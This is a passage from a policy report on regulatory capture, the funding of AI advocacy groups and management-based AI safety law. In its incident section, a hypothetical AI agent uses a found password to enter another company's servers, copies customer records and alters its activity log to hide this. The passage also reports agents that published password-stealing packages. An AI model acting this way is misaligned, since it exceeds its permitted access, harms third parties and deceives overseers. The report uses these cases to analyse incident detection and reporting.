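Advisory panels are cheaper than any of these, but companies can dominate them. Von Knebel cites the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

### Evidence on the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators or evaluators and the companies they oversee. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI, then became head of AI safety at the American centre, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Officials might be lenient towards a company they could later work for, but such moves may only mean that regulators and companies want the same scarce expertise.

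Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) looked for leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications for clients. These examiners granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also more lenient toward other firms near their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the patents were worse.

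Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found, by contrast, that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 of the agency's civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how much money the agency recovered relative to investors' losses, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed. They also found signs of weaker enforcement in some groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

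The SEC study can't completely rule out that the best lawyers got both the strongest cases and the best job offers. Any study that identifies favours by looking at who later got a job will miss officials who did favours but were never hired.

### Currying favour and showing skill

An official who wants a job in industry can win favour by being lenient, or show skill by doing her current job well, which may mean being tough. Her choice depends partly on what the future employer wants. A law firm that files patents gains directly from a lenient patent examiner, whereas one that defends companies in court wants someone who knows how to win cases, and it gets more clients when enforcement is tough.

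Whether an official favours a possible future employer also depends on who can see her work. Few people notice when a patent examiner grants one undeserved patent, but an SEC lawyer argues against the kind of firm that might hire her, so those firms see her work directly. Favours are also easier to hide when an official has a lot of discretion. For example, she could give one company extra time to comply and describe the decision as reasonable.

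Secrecy about test results could make leniency more attractive to government testers. As an invented example, suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in one developer's model, and reporting it lowers her chance of a job offer from that developer by 10 percentage points. If the finding is published, it raises her chance of an offer from each of four rivals by 5 points, so she can expect 0.1 more offers (4 × 0.05 − 0.1). If the finding stays secret, the rivals never learn of it and she can expect 0.1 fewer.

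A developer might also admire the work of the official who tests its models and want to hire her. The incentive to show skill should therefore be strongest for staff who look for flaws in models, and the incentive to curry favour strongest for officials who decide on fines, exemptions and deadlines. These incentives may also depend on how long an official has left in the job. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later work in industry become more supportive of it in their final year in office.

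### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

Regulators can also deputise a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has done this for decades. It used to appoint the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported directly to FAA staff. A 2005 rule let Boeing choose and manage these engineers itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw about 1,500 of them. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all such work itself.

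The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development without clearly telling all the FAA staff who needed to know. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

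In September 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee reported that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. They found that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had known of safety problems but had not passed them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, a problem that more expert staff would not have solved.

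Delegation was only part of the cause. Flying had become much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. Boeing also admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they could have deceived an agency that did more of the work itself.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and give them advisers from its own staff.
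- It must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical systems.
- Managers who interfere with these employees' work for the FAA can face penalties.

The employees still work for Boeing. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect the employees' pay and layoff ranking.

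AI regulators already rely on developers for much of their information. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies machine learning security, told Goldman that the nonprofit had identified 23 security risks inside frontier models that only the vendors manage. If a law let developers' staff certify their employers' models, the regulator would need enough experts to repeat some of the tests. It would also need control over who the certifiers were and how their managers treated them.

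### Shared outlook at the New York Fed

Officials can also come to see problems as the industry does even if they don't want a job there. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the banks at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out what its supervisors had missed and why.

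Beim and his team interviewed about two dozen people, who described an organisation where staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and long rounds of internal consultation removed strong opinions. Supervisors who worked inside the banks deferred to them and depended on their cooperation for information. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one said. Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and encouraging them to disagree.

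His evidence came from interviews at one institution after the crisis, so it can't show how much this deference contributed to the crisis. The evidence also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, which requires evidence that the banks' deliberate efforts changed policy.

Hiring outspoken people does not guarantee that a regulator will back their findings. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

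von Knebel describes three ways in which this kind of capture happens: regulators see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to their status, or become loyal to them through regular contact. All three could affect AI regulators, whose staff often come from the same universities and companies as the people they test. The American centre's office in San Francisco makes it easier to recruit specialists but also puts them in the industry's social circle. Rotating testers between developers would limit their loyalty to any one company, but not a belief common to the whole industry.

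### Cooling-off periods, recusal and divestment

A cooling-off period restricts the work an official can do after leaving. American law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on, and usually bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for a year. The 2020 aviation law extended a two-year ban to certification engineers, which stops them from dealing with the FAA on behalf of a company they had overseen.

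These rules restrict particular activities, and most former officials can still work in the industry. A complete ban would better protect the public from favours but would deter more recruits. An engineer who spends two years at the American centre on $169,279 a year instead of earning $557,000 a year gives up about $775,000. If she were then barred from working for any frontier developer for a year and earned $250,000 elsewhere, she would lose another $307,000, raising her total loss by about 40%. The government could pay her during that year, but the money would have to come from a budget that is already too small.

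Recusal means staying out of decisions because of a conflict of interest. American officials must normally avoid specific matters involving a former employer for a year, and must also stay out of matters affecting a company they are discussing a job with. A large agency can work around this, but if two of a team's four cyber specialists used to work at OpenAI, the team might have only two people left to test OpenAI's next model.

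Recusal also doesn't fully remove a financial conflict when there are only a few competitors. A tester who owned Anthropic shares could step aside from Anthropic's models and still profit from a harsh report on OpenAI's. Selling the shares solves this, and American law can let officials postpone the tax on the gains. But a recruit whose shares are in an unlisted company, or under a lock-up, may not be able to sell them for months. She would also normally lose her unvested equity when she left for government, and for many engineers that equity could be worth more than several years of a public salary.

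If the Washington Post's account is right, the administration excluded Burns because of his former employer. A rule barring everyone with such a background would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are trained. A regulator could hire them and use recusal and divestment to deal with specific conflicts.

Bank regulation offers a narrower model for restricting where people work after they leave government. Since 2004, American law has barred a bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after she leaves if she had lead responsibility for examining it for at least two months of her final year. She can join any other bank. The patent and SEC studies suggest that a similar rule would suit officials who decide on an AI developer's fines or exemptions, since they have the most to gain from doing the developer a favour. The rule would do less good if applied to staff who look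 for flaws in models, because a reputation for finding flaws helps them get hired.

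## How funding and staffing shape AI advocacy groups

No law requires people to wait before moving between AI companies and the groups that campaign about those companies. The groups have no guaranteed income, so a campaigner who criticises a donor, or a company in which a donor owns shares, can put her colleagues' salaries at risk.

### Who pays for campaigns on AI

| Type of group | Example | Where its money comes from |
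|---|---|---|
| Industry association | Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, including Amazon and Google |
| Election committees against strict rules | Leading the Future | Venture capitalists, OpenAI's president and his wife |
| Election committees for stricter rules | Public First | Donors including Anthropic's chief executive |
| Safety group | Future of Life Institute | Mostly one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 |
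| Consumer group | Public Citizen | Members and foundations, but no companies |
| Civil liberties group | Center for Democracy & Technology | Foundations and technology companies |
| Academic centre | Institute for Ethics in AI, Munich | Its university, and $7.5 million from Facebook to start it |

The election committees are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people gave $75 million of that. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

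Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. This condition may have little effect if the nonprofit has other donors. For example, if it had already set aside $5 million of their money for policy research, it could pay for the research with Anthropic's gift and spend the $5 million on campaign advertisements.

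AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

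Filings don't always show where the money ends up. The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That paper summarizes an analysis by Sledge, whose outlet, The Intercept, got no response from Leading the Future.

Many AI safety groups rely on a few wealthy people. One of the field's largest funders is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute depends less on yearly grants because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Civil rights and consumer groups often have paying members, but they also compete for foundation grants.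 In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people.

### How money acts without instructions

A donor can change what a group does without asking for anything. From 2007 to 2010 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, accepted more than $25 million for its campaign against coal, mostly from the head of Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas producer. The club already opposed coal, but the money helped it campaign harder against coal, the main competitor of gas, than against gas itself. Similarly, if one donor fears human extinction from AI and another fears biased hiring software, both could fund honest research, but the richer donor's concern would get more attention.

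Donors also choose groups that already agree with them. For example, 20 groups might be evenly split on whether to pause AI development. If a donor funds eight of the ten that want a pause and two of the ten that don't, 80% of the funded groups will want a pause. A legislator who hears only from the funded groups will overestimate how much experts agree.

Self-censorship is harder to detect. A researcher may leave out a critical paragraph because she guesses that a donor would dislike it. The donor might not have minded, and never learns that she left it out.

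Fear of losing a grant is strongest when one donor provides most of a group's money. A group with a $3 million budget might get $1.8 million from a single foundation. If publishing a report raised the chance of losing that grant by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $180,000, roughly the cost of employing one researcher. If ten donors gave $180,000 each and the report put only one of those grants at the same risk, the expected loss would be $18,000.

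In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with a team led by Barry Lynn two months after Lynn praised a European fine on Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, who was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from Schmidt's family foundation. Lynn blamed Google's influence. Google denied any part in the decision, and New America's president said Lynn had not been open with colleagues. Even if the president was right, researchers elsewhere may have concluded that criticising a donor was risky.

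### Corporate grants and comments to regulators

The best evidence on whether company money affects what nonprofits say comes from American rulemaking. Officials who read public comments on a proposed rule may trust a company's argument more if a charity with no obvious stake agrees with it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matches about 981,000 comments that organisations made between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of 532 large companies. The study covers about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented at least once.

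For every pairing of a company and a nonprofit in every year, the researchers checked whether both had commented on the same rule. They had in only 0.175% of cases. Shared comments were 76% more likely when the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, equivalent to a rise from 0.175% to about 0.308%. That estimate compares each pair with itself over time, so it isn't simply a result of companies giving to their usual allies. The increase was still 46% after the researchers also accounted for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active. Donations made the year after a comment showed no such link in this stricter test.

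Recent grants were also associated with slightly more similar wording, by around 5% of a standard deviation. Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. Their explanations of final rules were closer to those companies' comments by about 16% of a standard deviation, and agencies that usually name commenters were more than twice as likely to cite the company. These results cover only the agencies' explanations, so they don't show whether the agencies changed the rules themselves.

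Bertrand and colleagues discuss whether nonprofits may adjust their comments to please a donor, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a rule is coming up. The timing makes some influence plausible but can't rule out the second explanation. Either way, officials could be misled, because they would hear more from nonprofits that agreed with the company without knowing why.

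Some cases fit the harsher interpretation. Peabody Coal stopped funding the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights group, after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the environmental regulator. According to the NAACP, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends". But most corporate giving probably has no political purpose. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

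The study of comments suggests two opposite predictions for AI. The link between grants and comments tended to be stronger in industries dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is. Nonprofits that specialise in research or policy, as many AI groups do, seemed harder to influence, but the evidence for this was weak. The study also left out direct gifts from companies and their executives, which it could not trace, and these gifts make up much of the known money in AI advocacy.

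### What the Grey Hoodie Project can show

Professors also advise governments on AI, and many have received money from technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Their title, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists.

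One study identified 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Thirty-three had disclosed enough about their funding to classify, and 19 of those (58%) had received company money at some point. The other 16 could not be classified, so the share for all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Including company funding during graduate school and past company jobs or internships raises the count from 19 to 32 of the 33.

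The study used disclosures to identify which professors had ties to companies, but it didn't measure the effects of those ties. It didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, and it counted a small award from years ago the same as a large current grant. The share with company money was also 58% among all AI professors whose funding was known, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove the companies meant to influence anyone, and that four elite universities don't represent academia as a whole. They argue that the incentives distort research even if nobody intends it, but they don't have the data to test this.

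### Donors and staff with ties to AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. He later went to work at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

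Some people work for more than one advocacy group, and others join one after leaving an AI developer. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped to found Public First and leads the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Advocates who hope to work for a developer have a reason to criticise it gently. Former employees may have the opposite bias if they left on bad terms, but they know where to look for problems. Some still own shares in the company they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who kept his OpenAI equity after refusing to sign its exit agreement, later founded a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

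Anthropic's staff could soon be among the biggest donors in the field. If they gave away 1% of the $232 billion in shares they reportedly held at the company's listing, the gifts would total $2.3 billion, more than 30 times what METR raised in six months. A group that accepted such gifts (METR does not) might worry that criticising Anthropic would lower the value of its donors' shares and so reduce their next gifts. The public might not know about the gifts, because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let them recommend grants without publishing their names.

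The OpenAI Foundation has an even more direct interest, because most of its wealth is its stake in the company, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. The recipients could spend the money as they liked, which limits the Foundation's influence over what they work on. But a recipient hoping for another grant might still avoid criticising OpenAI.

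Many recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's grants are community groups that don't campaign on AI. Grants to such groups can still matter politically. *Hall of Mirrors* lists a Louisiana homeless shelter that had received AT&T money among the charities that supported the company's planned merger with T-Mobile. Nobody appears to have tested whether the OpenAI Foundation's grants affect what recipients say.

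### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Leaders of the AI safety movement attacked Anthropic the day before its shares began trading, which suggests that money from the company's investors and staff does not control the movement. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

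The signers included Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. He signed even though Tallinn, his co-founder, was one of Anthropic's first big investors. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another safety group, also signed. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers also included people who usually disagree with them, such as Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

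The statement is good evidence that ties to Anthropic don't silence everyone, but it can't show how many people they do silence. A group that didn't sign might have feared for its funding, disliked the wording or agreed with Anthropic's argument that safety-minded companies should be among the leaders.

Financial interests can also encourage criticism. Igor Babuschkin, one of the signatories, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These connections don't make the accusations false. The organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development even if rivals did not, which readers can check against Anthropic's published policies.

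### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, were part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk. OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him.

One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home at dinner time, while legislators were still debating the bill. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders and for every document about SB 53, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's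 *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing the brief. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually start with broad requests and negotiate them down. He said the process server had phoned Calvin in advance. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, as The Decoder reported.

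*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He said that neither he nor his group had taken part in Musk's case. Shortly before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring, the company asked Johnston for the names of his funders and all his documents about its governance. Johnston said that a full answer would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. Kwon said that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position and that this raised the question of who was funding it.

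OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, because a rival that secretly funded its critics would mislead the public much as *Hall of Mirrors* describes. But the requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance went far beyond that. In August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily stopped OpenAI from gathering more evidence on Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's role in that offer (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order did not settle whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper.

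Encode refused to hand over its private messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered its objection. But even an unsuccessful subpoena can do some harm. A group with one employee has to stop its other work to deal with it, and people who spoke to the group in confidence may be more careful next time.

### Safeguards for advocacy groups

A group can limit how much it takes from any one donor, or refuse some donors. Public Citizen, for example, accepts no money from companies or governments. With a cap of 20% per donor, losing one grant would hurt a group but not force it to close. Small groups would struggle to meet the cap because they often start with a single grant. Donors could help by promising unrestricted money for several years at a time, so that a group would not face a renewal decision soon after each critical report.

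Readers can judge a group's funding for themselves if the group discloses it, but American law requires little disclosure. Charities can remove most donors' names from the tax returns they publish. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own funders secret. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches, she and her colleagues called companies' charitable grants "virtually undetectable" to citizens and officials who lack detailed records. Agencies could require anyone who comments on a proposed AI rule to name recent funders that have also commented on it.

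If an AI advocacy group publishes a list of its donors, a hostile company or government can use it to choose whom to pressure. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to reveal its members, who risked losing their jobs or being attacked. AI groups could reduce this danger by naming companies, foundations and very large donors, but not people who give small amounts. They could also say which donors and senior staff own shares in the companies the groups write about.

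Members who elect the board can replace leaders who listen too closely to donors, but only if they know who the donors are. The Sierra Club's members elect its board, yet they learned only in 2012 that the club had taken money from the gas industry, after it had stopped doing so. Many AI safety groups have no members, which would also make member control difficult.

A board can protect staff from donors if the donors don't sit on it. The Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no board seats and no veto over its positions, though they can still stop paying. But a board can fail to notice a problem until it becomes public. GLAAD, a gay rights group, supported the AT&T merger while receiving money from the company, and its president and six board members resigned only after the endorsement made headlines.

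Advocacy staff also need a way to object when a director shelves a report that might upset a donor. The group could let the report's author appeal to a board member with no ties to that donor, or publish it under her own name. In a group of three people, everyone depends on the same grants, so several small groups could share an outside reviewer who takes no money from any of their donors.

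## How internal design and written rules depend on each other

Much of the money in AI advocacy goes to fights over legislation. But whoever wins, a company's own staff do most of what an AI law requires. They run the tests, notice when something goes wrong and decide whether to tell the government.

### Three ways to write a rule

A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as a sprinkler in every hotel room. An outcome rule sets a standard for results, such as a limit on the particles in chimney smoke, and lets the company choose how to meet it. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep records.

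| | Invented example for AI | What the regulator needs | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Store unreleased models on computers with no internet connection | Knowledge of which measures work | Install the measure |
| Outcome rule | Refuse at least 9,999 in 10,000 requests for help with weapons | A reliable test of the result | Find a method that meets the limit |
| Management-based rule | Write and follow a plan to prevent theft and misuse | Enough expertise to judge the plan, and enough access to see whether staff follow it | Analyse its risks, plan and keep records |

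Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based regulation suits industries where companies differ a lot and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI fits that description. Evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer, and a fixed list of safeguards could be out of date within a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a similar approach. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management while it checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws.

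The weakness of this approach is that a plan's quality depends on the people who write it. An inspector can check a hotel for sprinklers no matter who runs it. But a safety plan written by people under pressure to launch a product could be thorough and well organised but far too lenient, and an inspector would need nearly as much expertise as the company to notice.

Some in the industry object for a different reason. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes a policy analyst's complaint that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This fairly describes much of the law, but the law addresses catastrophic risks, and a state that waited for tangible harm would act too late.

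### What current laws ask of a company's organisation

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. One topic is the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry out the rest. The law doesn't specify what those practices should be, so a company could apparently comply with a framework that lets the head of product approve her own launches, as long as it disclosed this and followed the framework.

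A stricter draft would have made developers pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety rules, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's records.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A guide by METR describes it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois's yearly audits will check whether a company followed its procedures but not whether its models are safe.

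The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes much further into how a company organises itself. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a large company meets the duty to assign responsibility if it does the following:

- gives oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another independent body
- makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks their work creates
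- has a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitor those risks
- appoints someone, such as a head of audit, to assure the board that the controls are adequate, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent

This is the banks' three lines model with a board above it. The separate monitoring executive also resembles the technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA after the Columbia accident. A company can choose another arrangement, but it would have to show that its version was good enough.

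Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Some of the code's examples of a healthy culture, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, would be easy to fake, though it would be harder to fake others, such as anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and it may face more requests for information, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

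### One incident from detection to response

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has signed the EU code and also sells its models in New York. It leaves an AI agent to repair software overnight. The agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter another company's servers. It copies customer records and then edits its activity log to hide what it did, but nobody is hurt.

On Monday an automated monitor flags the altered log and issues 300 other alerts. The incident may never be discovered if nobody has time to read them, or if someone has switched off the monitor to speed up testing. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with proposed amendments to SB 53, recommends a duty to maintain reasonable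 detection procedures, partly to discourage deliberate ignorance. The EU code already requires companies to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because staff may otherwise lose or overwrite it, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

On Wednesday an engineer reads the alert and tells her manager, who needs the agent for a Friday deadline. He records the altered log as a software fault and closes the alert. If nobody outside the team reviews closed alerts, the case goes no further, and the company's lawyers could later argue that the company never discovered an incident. The company could prevent this by sending every altered log to a separate safety team. The engineer could also use the company's anonymous channel for reporting danger, but she might not think of one odd log as a danger.

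If the report does reach the lawyers, they have to decide whether the law covers it.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it reportable? | Only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Much the same test | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
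| What to report | A short description and why the incident qualifies | Much the same | The chain of events and the response, with an analysis of the causes later |

Under California's SB 53, all but one kind of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining kind depends on whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which LawAI thinks no developer could judge with confidence. The company's own employees make that judgement, and if they report to a manager with a deadline to meet, they will probably decide that the risk has not materially increased.

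European law is also unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which may mean only physical property. The European Commission reads the Act as covering serious cybersecurity breaches too, but its reading doesn't bind the courts. The Act also may not apply to a model that the company never sold in Europe. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI suggests that the unclear law may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report it.

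A report to California's Office of Emergency Services might contain only a few sentences. SB 53 does not authorise the office to order a technical investigation or to warn other developers whose agents might do the same. The EU AI Office would receive much more, including a final report within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, and the Commission could demand documents. Either office would still need skilled staff and leaders willing to act. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns that AI laws are brittle if they depend on a cooperative executive branch.

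Some invented figures show how these weaknesses combine. Suppose the company detects 90% of its serious incidents, staff pass on half of those, the lawyers report 80% of what reaches them, and the regulator handles 90% of reports well. Only 32% of incidents then get a proper response (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). A fine large enough to make the lawyers report everything would raise this to 41%. If staff instead passed on 90% of detected incidents, the share would rise to 58% without a larger fine. A larger fine could also make managers more reluctant to learn about incidents.

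### When planning laws and self-policing work

In the 1980s and 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. In Massachusetts, a factory had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out. Lori Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 factories across the country to compare those under planning laws with those in other states, before and after the laws took effect. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

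The effect seemed to fade after about six years, perhaps because factories made the easy improvements first. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the reported reduction may not have been real.

Even if the whole effect was real, AI companies might respond less than factories. A factory that wastes chemicals has to buy more of them, so planning could reveal savings that managers had overlooked. But if planning shows an AI company that it needs three more weeks of testing, the extra testing costs it money. Management-based rules should therefore work better for AI where safety and profit coincide, as in protecting models from theft, than where they conflict.

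Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied whether companies that promise to police themselves follow through. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to see which sites improved their compliance after committing to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when inspectors often visited them and their competitors, and less likely when they had poor compliance records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties.

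The sites chose whether to take part, so the improvement could partly reflect better managers. A later study provides stronger evidence on inspection itself. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

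Self-policing therefore seems to work best alongside inspection, especially for companies with a bad record. SB 53 provides for reports and fines but no routine inspections of developers.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without specifying how to prevent it. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, she found that many had created equal-opportunity offices and rules, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. She and her colleagues later examined about 1,000 federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated such offices and rules as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

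Compliance structures can change outcomes, which is consistent with Edelman's work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which measures brought more women and Black people into management. Diversity training did little by itself. Committees responsible for the results did better, raising the odds of a manager coming from one of these groups by roughly 12% to 27%, depending on the group. Training also worked better in workplaces where someone was responsible for results.

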